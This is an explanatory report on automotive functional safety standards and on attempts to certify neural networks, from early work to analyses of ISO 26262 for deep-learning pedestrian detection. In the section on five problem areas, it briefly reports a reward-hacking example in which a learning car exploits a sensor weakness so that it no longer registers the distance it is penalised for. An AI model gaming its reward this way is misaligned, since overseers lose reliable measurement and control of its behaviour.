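# How automotive safety engineers tried to certify neural networks, and what frontier AI safety took from them

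## What is automotive functional safety, and what is a safety case?

Functional safety is the part of vehicle safety that deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as an airbag that fires on an empty road or a brake controller that locks a wheel. Car makers and their suppliers follow one main standard for it, ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It adapts IEC 61508, an older and more general standard for industrial control systems, to cars with a human driver. From the early 2010s, engineers also had to assess neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Much of what they tried builds on ISO 26262 and on the safety case, a form of written argument from British industry that some developers of the most capable AI models have since adopted.

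### Malfunction, hazard and risk

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that ISO 26262 defines its terms more narrowly than everyday speech does. A malfunction is a failure or any behaviour the designers did not intend. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury to people, so a fault that can only damage the car falls outside the standard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers cannot remove all risk, so they have to remove unreasonable risk, which is risk that society would find unacceptable in the given context.

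Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, and someone must decide to accept it. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) write that a system that fulfils ISO 26262 still has some residual risk, but at a level that is acceptable by the industry's standards.

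Hardware and software need different treatment because they fail differently. A chip can fail at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Software does not wear out, but it can contain errors from mistaken specifications or coding bugs, which recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers cannot test software exhaustively, so the standard relies heavily on a disciplined development process, which Schildbach says is widely considered the most crucial factor in software quality.

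### Emergency braking, from hazard to test

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead with radar, a camera or both, and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Under ISO 26262, engineers first describe what such a function does at the level of the whole vehicle. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list ways the function could malfunction, place each one in a driving situation, and call the combination a hazardous event.

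In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) workshop they held for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They found two opposite ways it could fail. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for nothing, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

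Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure (E) runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in the driving situation. It does not measure how often the malfunction occurs.
- Controllability (C) runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Schildbach's shortcut for reading the standard's table is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives QM (quality management), which means that ordinary engineering practice is enough.

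Take unintended full braking on a motorway. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking at motorway speed, with traffic behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| The same, if the raters count only the time when another car follows closely | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| The same as the first, if most drivers could override the braking in time | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
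| Full braking at low speed, with light injuries at worst | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | B |

Lowering the rating on any scale by one step lowers the level by one. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists failure of the rear lights on both sides under ASIL A and inadvertent airbag deployment under ASIL D. Becker and colleagues assigned ASIL D to unintended deceleration in their analysis of a generic braking system. ASIL D requires the top rating on all three scales, so they must have found at least one driving situation that met that condition.

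These numbers are judgements, and competent people disagree about them. For another hazard, unintended propulsion, one of Becker's analysts rated a driving situation C2 and another rated it C3, and they never agreed. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, tried to make the ratings more objective by simulating an emergency brake that fails to act. They based severity on the speed difference at impact and controllability on the time left before impact. When a car 12 metres ahead braked hard, the crash came after 1.0 second at 41 km/h, which rates as ASIL D. With a 40-metre gap, the impact was slightly faster, at 44 km/h, but the driver had 4.3 seconds, and the rating fell to ASIL B.

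Sini and Violante then gave the safety goal as a whole ASIL B, reasoning that a driver who follows at 12 metres is misusing the system. Becker and colleagues gave each hazard its worst-case level, which would have made this goal ASIL D. A simulator can supply the speeds and times, but people still choose the thresholds and decide which situations count. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), a recommended practice, can help engineers make these choices with a method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

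Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, gives this example: "Unintended activation of the emergency brake must be prevented." The goal has the same ASIL as its hazard and prescribes no technology. Engineers refine it into a functional requirement, for instance that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. A technical requirement might then have the brake controller reject any braking request with a faulty checksum, and software and hardware requirements would specify how. Every requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. Becker and colleagues started with eight safety goals for a conventional braking system and derived 198 functional safety requirements, 91 of them for the control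 module alone.

The ASIL sets how rigorous the work must be. The standard lists methods in tables and rates how strongly it recommends each one at each level. For error handling in software, it highly recommends graceful degradation (shedding functions in a controlled way) at ASIL C and D, and independent parallel redundancy only at D. For random hardware failures, Schildbach gives a target of 10 failures per billion hours of operation at ASIL D and 100 at ASIL C or B.

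Engineers draw the whole process as a letter V. The left side goes down from the safety goals to the system design and then the detailed requirements, with each level more specific than the one above. At the bottom, programmers write the code and hardware engineers build the circuits. The tests go up the right side, and each one checks the level across from it. Unit tests check single pieces of software, integration tests check how the pieces work together, and validation in the vehicle checks the safety goals.

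Becker and colleagues propose a test for the goal of preventing unintended deceleration. The car travels at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic. The driver is not braking, but another vehicle system has requested some braking. The testers then inject a fault, such as commanding more brake pressure than that system requested or sending a stray signal that imitates a braking request. To pass, the braking system must detect the fault, brake only as much as it should, warn the driver and enter a safe state. One such state keeps core functions like antilock braking and switches off extras such as emergency braking.

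The tolerable amount of unintended braking is a separate decision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) works through a benchmark from ISO 21448, a companion standard. Under this benchmark, the emergency brake must not activate without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is cautious because many false activations don't cause a crash.

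ISO 21448 exists because systems that sense their surroundings can behave hazardously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses (ISO, 2022). For example, a camera system can misidentify a shadow as a person. Engineers call such a shortfall a functional insufficiency.

### How a neural network learns to detect pedestrians

Many camera-based systems use a neural network to detect whether the object ahead is a person. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) distinguishes components written in a programming language from components that are trained models. To train a pedestrian detector, developers collect thousands of images in which a box marks each pedestrian, rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Before training,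 its output is useless. A training program measures how far the output is from the marked boxes, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. YOLO, the detector that Borg and colleagues used, divides each image into a grid. For each cell it predicts boxes with a confidence score and a class such as "pedestrian", and a final step removes duplicates. The developers keep some images out of training and use them to count two kinds of mistake described in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021). A false negative is a person the detector misses, and a false positive is a report of a person who is not there. Some errors nearly always remain, which is one reason trained detectors fit ISO 26262 badly.

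### The safety case

All this work produces many analyses, requirements and test reports. ISO 26262 also calls for a safety case, which explains why, taken together, they show that the product is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a widely used definition, under which the argument and its evidence must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An argument that holds for emergency braking on dry motorways may therefore fail in a snowy town.

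Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of a safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. The UK Ministry of Defence also wrote safety cases into its standards for military equipment. In each of these fields, the operator or supplier has to show why its own system is safe, whereas under an older style of regulation it would have followed a list of rules. Engineers are supposed to begin the case early in development and keep it current until the system goes out of service. Critics use the term "paper safety" when engineers write the case afterwards to justify a finished design.

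Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, and in the 1990s researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw them. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim that is either true or false. A box with rounded ends holds context, and a circle holds a solution, GSN's word for a piece of evidence. A small argument about emergency braking needs four boxes:

| Box | Shape | Text | Connection |
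|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | Unintended emergency braking poses no unreasonable risk | Top of the diagram |
| Context 1 | Rounded box | Motorway driving at up to 130 km/h | Hollow-headed arrow from Goal 1 |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The brake controller rejects false braking requests | Solid-headed arrow from Goal 1 |
| Solution 1 | Circle | Report of the fault-injection tests | Solid-headed arrow from Goal 2 |

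The diagram reads from the top down. Goal 1 holds, in the stated context, because Goal 2 holds, and Goal 2 holds because of the test report. The diagram makes it easy to see that the argument has a gap, since it covers only false requests, and an error inside the controller could also cause unintended braking. A sound case would add a goal for each cause and, above those goals, a parallelogram stating the strategy, such as "argue over every known cause of unintended braking". The notation does not show whether the list of causes is complete or the tests were adequate.

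Safety cases have since spread to frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Feakins and colleagues adopt a definition that changes as the field advances, under which frontier systems "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Unlike a pedestrian detector, which does one job in one kind of place, a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions or run a long task on a computer, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, usually in relation to catastrophic harm.

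### What "certify" can mean

People in the car industry use "certified" to mean several things, often only that a company has met the requirements of a standard. ISO 26262 is not itself law in the European Union or the United States, but it carries legal weight. Schildbach notes that a German manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have recognised or avoided given the state of technology, and experts consider ISO 26262 a more or less complete record of that state. The standard provides for three kinds of compliance check: reviews of individual documents, audits of the process and an assessment of the finished item. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the reviewers must be.

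The lawyer Ekkehard Helmig described the limits of these checks in an article for the conference organiser IQPC. The hazard analysis depends on assumptions about how drivers react, which no audit can confirm or refute. A company that complies with ISO 26262 therefore cannot claim that its products are absolutely safe, and in Helmig's view it must tell drivers about the residual risk.

Inspection companies such as TÜV SÜD assess components, software tools and development processes against ISO 26262 and issue certificates for those that comply. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. ISO 26262 allows an assessor to work for the manufacturer if the assessor is sufficiently independent.

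In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. This procedure, called type approval, includes a set of fixed tests. Sini and Violante describe the tests in a 2012 regulation on emergency braking for heavy vehicles. In one of them, the vehicle approaches a stationary target at 80 km/h. In the United States, no agency approves a car in advance. The manufacturer declares that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can test cars later and order recalls.

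ISO's own documents also differ in standing. A full International Standard, such as ISO 26262, takes years because national standards bodies vote on its drafts. When an industry needs something sooner, ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS), which can also contain requirements but needs a narrower consensus. After a few years, ISO must turn a PAS into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO 21448 came out as a PAS in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came out as a PAS in December 2024. A technical report contains information but no requirements.

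## How were neural networks judged for safety-critical use before deep learning?

In the 1990s, researchers mostly outside the car industry began to ask how to certify a neural network. Their networks were small by today's standards. A typical one took in a few measurements from an engine or a medical sensor and produced a number or a category. Even so, the researchers ran into several of the difficulties that car engineers met twenty years later.

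In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) found that engineers had no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems. Developers could not specify a network in a way that was "not open to misinterpretation", or break it into useful parts and check each one, as they would with complex software. Morgan and Austin thought existing verification methods were unlikely to work, because people tend to use networks for problems whose solutions are hard to describe formally. Developers might need more complete testing instead. Morgan and Austin did see why proving that a network met a rigid specification might seem fairly easy, since a network is simpler than most software and suitable statistical methods exist.

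In 1996 Bedford, Morgan and Austin proposed requirements for a standard for certifying neural networks for safety-critical use. Many of the requirements concerned how teams are managed and how developers write code. Meeting such requirements can show that a team worked carefully, but it does not explain why the trained network behaves safely.

### Two applications under assessment

Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety and quality, studied the problem from an assessor's point of view. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997), by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, compares two ways to model a marine engine: coding equations worked out from the physics, and training a network on data from a running engine.

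The software that trains and runs a network is small and conventional, so assessors can certify it by existing methods. Nabney and colleagues at Aston compared training to compiling a program, with the weights as the resulting machine code. The data becomes part of the program and needs the same control as other project documents. People cannot read weights as they read source code, so the assessment has to be statistical. They thought this might be an advantage, since safety cases often set a limit on the probability of failure.

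Under their guidelines, assessors should check both that the team developed the network in a controlled way and that the network passed its tests, because neither check is enough alone. Developers should record the random numbers they used so that others can repeat the training. They should train several times from different starting points, because a single run can settle on a poor solution. A network is unreliable where it had little training data, so a safety-critical system should monitor its inputs for unfamiliar cases.

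The group tried the guidelines on Questar, which uses the electrical activity of the brain during sleep to score wakefulness every second. It analyses a night in 10 seconds, where a person needs about an hour, and clinicians use it as a diagnostic aid. The assessors praised the testing, which included a comparison with manual analysis on 7,200 samples. But the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had not asked clinicians how serious each kind of error would be. Questar tended to score unfamiliar data as "wakefulness" and had no check for such data. The developers had also built confidence measures, but these did not work well on new data.

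The other application, a prototype for engine management, was the closest this early work came to cars. Manufacturers normally tune an engine by experiment, judging ignition and fuel settings by performance, emissions, economy and driveability. They store the best settings in tables and interpolate between the stored values. The Aston researchers wanted a network to do the interpolation. The assessors found that the team had not ranked its objectives and had not tested an assumption about noise in the data. The team had shown only that the idea was feasible on part of the problem, so no driver's safety depended on the network.

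Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to check a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software. Two cases are weak evidence for this, especially since one was a prototype and the other left the diagnosis to a clinician. The group noted that there were few objective tests of whether data are good and representative. Where there was no quantitative test, assessors could only check that developers had followed rules of thumb, which the group considered undesirable for applications that need the highest integrity.

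Paulo Lisboa reviewed industrial uses of safety-related neural networks for the UK Health and Safety Executive in 2001. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), cite this review for its wide coverage of applications and name medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas. They say networks had only advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for one.

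Experimental aircraft were an exception. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes NASA flights in the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter, whose adaptive control system was meant to let the pilot keep flying normally if the aircraft lost some control surfaces. A neural network in the system adjusted the commands to the aircraft's controls. To verify such a system, engineers simulated it under very many randomly chosen conditions. The flights also had protections that a family car lacks, since they took place over a nearly empty part of the Mojave desert with a pilot on board.

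### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Kurd and Kelly, at the University of York, used Goal Structuring Notation to set out what a safety case for a neural network would have to show. They drew on British defence standards and an aerospace guideline, so their work came from older safety engineering, not from the car industry.

The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical setting. Three pieces of context limit this claim. Engineers must state which kind of network they mean. They should use a network only where conventional systems cannot provide the desired advantages. "Acceptably safe" means that the network satisfies the criteria below.

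| Criterion | What the network must do | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| G2: correct mapping | Turn inputs into outputs as the intended function requires, or do so for part of that function | Analysis of individual neurons and weights |
| G3: predictable and repeatable behaviour | Behave predictably given its training examples, and keep earlier correct outputs when it learns something new | Limits on learning, taken from the hazard analysis |
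| G4: tolerance of faulty inputs | Detect and suppress inputs outside a specified set, or remain in a safe state | A filter that admits only data from a validated region |
| G5: no hazardous outputs | Keep its output within safe limits, whatever the input | An output monitor or fixed bounds |

For a network that controls the fuel flow to a turbine, a fixed upper limit on the flow would support G5, and a filter that discards impossible temperature readings would support G4. G3 matters if the network keeps learning in service, because it could adapt to a worn engine and lose the ability to start a cold engine. G2 is the hardest to support because it concerns the right flow for every combination of inputs. Kurd and Kelly allow a network to cover only part of the intended function, provided engineers can identify and mitigate all the hazards in that part. They treat G4 as optional because its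 importance depends on the application.

Kurd and Kelly held that test performance alone could not support this argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's software standard, Defence Standard 00-55, distinguishes arguments based on testing from those based on analysis, and they held that a highly critical application needs both. If a turbine network is right in 99 of 100 test cases, its error rate is the same whether the one error is harmless or occurs in the condition that could destroy the turbine. Engineers who cannot see how the network arrives at its outputs will struggle to identify such hazards or to show that they have controlled them.

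Kurd and Kelly applied the same objection to methods that make networks more accurate. Developers can train several networks in different ways and combine their outputs, which reduces errors on a test set but doesn't show what function each network performs. Another method varies the inputs and records how the outputs change. This also treats the network as a black box, and Kurd and Kelly considered it insufficient for G2.

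Here Kurd and Kelly disagreed with the Aston group, which accepted that a network must be assessed statistically. They knew that no one could provide the analysis they wanted for an ordinary network. They wrote that such networks scatter their behaviour across the weights "in incomprehensible fashion". To get that analysis, they had to change the network itself.

### Networks made of readable rules

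Kurd and Kelly turned to hybrid networks, which store knowledge as rules that people can read. Experts write what they know as if-then rules, and an algorithm converts these into neurons and weights. Training then refines the rules and adds new ones. Afterwards, another algorithm extracts the rules, and engineers check them for hazards.

*Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) presents a neural network that uses fuzzy rules. A rule for a turbine might be "if the shaft speed is high and the temperature is rising, reduce the fuel slightly". Because "high" applies by degrees, several rules can be partly true at once, and the network blends their results. Engineers derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis and build them into the network as constraints. Kurd and Kelly call the constrained version a "safety critical artificial neural network",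 or SCANN.

The network learns in two stages. During development, training can change the structure of the network and add rules. Engineers then work out how far each rule could change without causing a hazard. Once in service, the network can adjust its rules only within those limits. The safety argument therefore covers the current rules and every change the network is allowed to make.

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, tried the method on a model of a jet engine. The network could adapt as the engine wore down, and they reported better cost efficiency than with conventional approaches. The results came from a simulation tool, so they show how engineers could build the argument, but an aviation authority might not have accepted it.

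Kurd and Kelly warned in 2003 that the constraints could restrict a network enough to hurt its performance. Forbidding all learning after delivery simplifies the safety argument, but the network can no longer adapt to wear. Limited learning preserves some of that ability to adapt, but requires experts to supply initial rules and analyse every permitted change.

The approach did not carry over to large image networks, mainly because its rules need inputs that mean something to an engineer, such as shaft speed or temperature. A camera image may contain a million pixels, and the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a pedestrian is present. Some earlier image networks avoided this difficulty because people had already simplified the images. In one project, researchers divided 119 colour images from British Aerospace into regions and described each region by 35 features.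 Their network then sorted the regions into 11 classes, such as road, car and sky. A deep network learns its own features from the pixels, which accounts for much of its accuracy, and nobody knows how to write an equivalent set of rules by hand.

The criteria are also harder to meet for a pedestrian detector. G5 works well for fuel flow because engineers can name a dangerous value in advance. For a pedestrian detector, "no pedestrian" is a normal output and usually correct. It is hazardous only when somebody is in the road, and a monitor would have to detect that person to catch the error. G2 and G4 depend on a specified function and a specified set of inputs, and engineers cannot fully write down either one for city streets. G3 is easier to meet, at least in part. If developers fix the weights before the car goes on sale, the detector cannot forget anything while the car is driving, although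 an update can still introduce new errors.

### What IEC 61508 recommended

During this research, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) was publishing IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 later adapted for cars. The standard has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest. Engineers often cite it as advising against artificial intelligence above SIL 1, and it does, but only within a narrow scope.

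A late draft of the software part, IEC (1997), lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" in a table of techniques for software architecture. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer can still use a technique marked this way by giving reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor. The neighbouring rows list other ways for software to handle faults while it runs, such as retrying a failed operation or shedding functions. The row therefore concerns AI that corrects faults in a system, and does not directly address a network whose main function is to find pedestrians.

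The row was still in the 2010 edition, with the same ratings, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post for Analog Devices. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, lists the row under software architecture and notes that it is under review.

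Another technique in the same table is more useful for a network that nobody can analyse. IEC (2000) defines a "safety bag" as an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification. It only ensures that the main computer's actions are safe, not necessarily correct. It resembles the output monitor that Kurd and Kelly suggest for G5, and both are weak when the monitor cannot identify which outputs are dangerous.

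Specialists have read IEC 61508's position on AI differently. Lundteigen's university course text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, says that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all. That is stricter than the table, but Lundteigen's reasons do not depend on the row about fault correction. The standard requires software to have a correct specification, behave predictably, and be simple enough for people to understand and verify. The training data specify a network only implicitly, and reviewers cannot check it as they would check code. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a KAN article by two German occupational safety experts, states that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on the subject. For a pedestrian detector, the standard's general requirements are a bigger obstacle than the fault-correction row that people usually cite.

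An engineer at Analog Devices found no mention of AI in the first edition of ISO 26262. In theory, car makers would then have to fall back on the guidance in IEC 61508, but the engineer noted that AI already seemed to be widely used in new automotive technology.

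## Why did deep learning perception not fit ISO 26262?

The general requirements in the first edition of ISO 26262 were difficult for neural networks to meet, although the standard did not forbid car makers to use them. Between 2012 and 2018, safety engineers in several countries examined which of these requirements a camera system could meet. The two main obstacles were that nobody could completely specify what such a system has to recognise, or read a trained network to see how it does so.

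### Insufficient models

In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues set out the specification problem for driver assistance in general, mentioning neural networks only in passing. Older functions such as antilock braking depend on the physics of the vehicle, which engineers can describe completely enough to show that a design is safe. A system that reacts to traffic must also estimate where objects are, interpret what they are and predict what they will do. Each of these steps relies on a simplified model of the world, which Spanfelner and colleagues call "insufficient" if it is incomplete or leaves out distinctions that matter.

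Their main example is an airbag, which should open in an accident and stay closed otherwise. No sensor can measure "an accident", so the designers used acceleration above some threshold instead. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash. The airbag opened, which led to an accident, although the software worked as specified. Such errors are rare, because only a small range of accelerations could mean either a crash or something harmless.

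Systems that watch the road face far more ambiguity. A radar that cannot measure height may mistake a drinks can or a drain cover for a car. A different sensor might solve that case, but others would remain. Developers test emergency brakes with dummy cars that look real to the sensor but cause no damage in a collision, so braking for one is strictly a mistake. A system also cannot be certain of a collision from physics alone until a few hundred milliseconds before it happens. To brake early enough to be useful, it must rely on assumptions about tyres, reaction times and other drivers that will sometimes be wrong.

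Spanfelner and colleagues concluded that such weaknesses are "fundamental and not avoidable", however good sensors and computers become. One of their reasons is that every detector trades missed objects against false alarms. This trade-off shows that some errors will remain, but not how many, and better detectors can make far fewer of both. Their argument about prediction is stronger, because no camera can determine whether a person at the kerb will step into the road.

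A car can therefore be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken, and ISO 26262 was not written for that case. Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, quote the standard's statement that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition to cover functional insufficiencies. They argued that excluding them would, for consistency, mean excluding airbags and stability control too, which would leave the standard largely useless. ISO instead covered the subject in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

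### The gap in the V model

Engineers designing an airbag start with a rule, even if it is too simple. For object recognition, they have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled driving. They choose a general-purpose function and adjust its parameters until it fits the samples. Machine learning is one way to do this. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line that closely fits a handful of points taken from a wave.

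This leaves a gap on the left side of the V, where each level of specification should follow from the one above. Engineers cannot derive a network's number of layers from the requirement "do not brake without cause". The same network could learn to sort photographs of flowers, and only training makes it specific to braking. On the right side of the V, unit tests can confirm that "neurons behave like neurons", but they cannot show whether the network will recognise a car. Tests of the trained system are relevant to the safety goal, but they cover only a sample of the situations it will meet.

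Spanfelner and colleagues proposed that engineers accept some residual risk from insufficient models and measure it, much as ISO 26262 already sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. For a video system, they would:

- list the conditions that disturb recognition and estimate how often each occurs;
- test combinations of these conditions, leaving out the very rare ones, to find the rate of false detections;
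- estimate how often a false detection would lead to unwanted braking;
- compare the result with an accepted rate, and keep monitoring cars after sale.

An outside assessor would judge the testing process, because Spanfelner and colleagues did not think anyone could evaluate an algorithm in general. Each developer would set its own accepted rate at first, but the researchers hoped that manufacturers and suppliers would later agree on a common one.

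Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, saw significant challenges in certifying the algorithms behind high-level autonomy, including machine learning. It seemed more achievable to design the rest of the system so that existing software safety methods would be enough. In their proposal, a complex component drives the car while a simpler monitor checks it and can put the car into a safe state. Engineers develop the monitor to a high ASIL by ordinary methods. The arrangement is close to the "safety bag" in IEC 61508 and is weak against missed pedestrians for the same reason. Koopman and Wagner also suggested injecting faults to test unusual situations more efficiently.

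### Five problem areas

Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo were the first to compare machine learning with the text of ISO 26262 in detail. They searched all ten parts of the standard for places where a trained component needs different treatment from a programmed one, and found five: hazards, faults, training sets, the level at which developers use learning, and the required software techniques. In April 2018, they took a version of the analysis to the car industry through SAE, the engineers' society.

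ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions. A driver who overestimates automated steering may stop watching the road and, over time, lose the skill needed to take over. This can cause a crash without any malfunction, and "misuse" does not describe it well. Salay and colleagues recommended broadening the definition of hazard to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact. They also considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and took an example of how it can fail from the AI safety literature. A car that loses points for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. They thought the existing definition covered this failure, because the cause is a fault in the reward.

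Trained components can have faults that ordinary code lacks, such as faults in the training data or the layout of the network. But these faults all make wrong outputs more frequent, and most software failures are also wrong outputs. Salay and colleagues therefore proposed no change to the standard's failure analysis. They asked only that the standard require fault-finding tools designed for machine learning, such as one that traces a misclassification back to bad training data.

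Their firmest advice was against end-to-end learning. Driving software usually has separate components for tasks such as lane detection and path planning. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues trained a single network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 depends on a stable structure of small components that an assessor can understand individually. Any parts inside an end-to-end network emerge during training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. In some cases, such a network also needs exponentially more training data than separate components do.

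Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning and allow machine learning only inside individual components. They acknowledged end-to-end learning's successes at the time, and developers have since put end-to-end systems on public roads. They objected because the standard's methods could not assess such a system, not because it had been shown to drive badly. The same objection applies to any single trained component that does too much.

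### What is a pedestrian?

"Identify pedestrians" is a clear requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard, but it is hard to refine. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) tried the rule that an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian. This description does not fit a person in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden behind a sign. Another rule, that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall, excludes a lamp post but not a dustbin. "Leg" and "head" are also as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian" is.

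Salay and colleagues (2017) cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture such categories only partly and that people also need examples. They infer that some perception tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable" and may require machine learning. On this view, engineers turned to learning because they had no specification. Research on human categories cannot prove that no adequate rule exists, but the failed definitions suggest that one would be hard to find.

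A set of training images cannot replace the missing specification, because it contains a limited number of examples and a specification applies to an unlimited number of cases, including ones nobody has seen. Dangerous situations are rare, so the set may include few of them. Training also fits the network to the images in the set, so good results on them are weak evidence of how it will perform on other images.

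Salay and colleagues said the standard could require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify. For other functions, they recommended replacing the demand for a complete specification with a partial one, together with requirements for the training data and a measure of how well the data cover the possible inputs. They doubted that more data alone could make errors rare enough at a high ASIL, so they wanted further protection there, such as several recognisers trained on different data, or a "safety envelope" that limits the network to actions known to be safe.

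Salay and Czarnecki turned this advice into draft requirements. Before using machine learning, a team would have to show that it could not program the function acceptably. Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 metres" specifiable and "detect pedestrians within 10 metres" not. If a car only has to avoid whatever is ahead, the team should program an obstacle detector without defining "pedestrian". But if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it still has to identify which one is a pedestrian.

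One useful kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output the same. If *F* is the pedestrian detector, *I* is an image and *g* is a change such as adding snow, the requirement is

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*.

This single line covers an unlimited number of images. Engineers can use it to generate extra training images and to check the finished network. But it tests only consistency, so a network that misses the same child in both sunshine and snow still satisfies it.

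Other draft requirements concern what the network has learned. Teams would have to show that every feature it uses is causally related to the answer. For example, the network could not use an image's average brightness to detect pedestrians, even if the two happened to correlate in one data set. Teams would also have to check that the network passed each test for the right reason. These requirements suit the problem, but a team can meet them only if it can interpret the network.

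### The audit of software techniques

Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software, lists techniques that developers should use. Salay and colleagues counted 75, of which 34 apply to single software units and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that only units would be trained, and sorted the 34 into three groups:

| Verdict | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | Testing values at the boundaries of the permitted range | The tester looks only at inputs and outputs |
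| Applies if adapted | Walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step | Reviewers cannot follow a network's weights this way |
| Does not apply | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has no counterpart to this rule |

About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied, but mostly at the lower ASILs, which cover less serious risks.

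The 40% figure overstates the loss. Ten of the 34 techniques are design principles for source code, such as limits on pointers and a ban on recursion. Salay and Czarnecki later judged this whole group inapplicable, and it alone would account for 29 of the 40 percentage points. Losing a rule about pointers does no harm in a network that has none, but the rule's purpose of preventing bugs and helping people understand the program still matters. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard require techniques by their intent and maturity. For example, it could require an accepted way of making an implementation clearer without prescribing how to name variables.

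The follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki gives a better idea of what a network loses. They list 83 methods, apparently because they include eight coding guidelines that the earlier count left out. They gave each recommended method a weight of 1 and each highly recommended method a weight of 2, then calculated the share of the total weight that remains when engineers lack either a specification or an implementation they can interpret. They calculated this share separately for verification, which includes reviews and proofs, and for testing, and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

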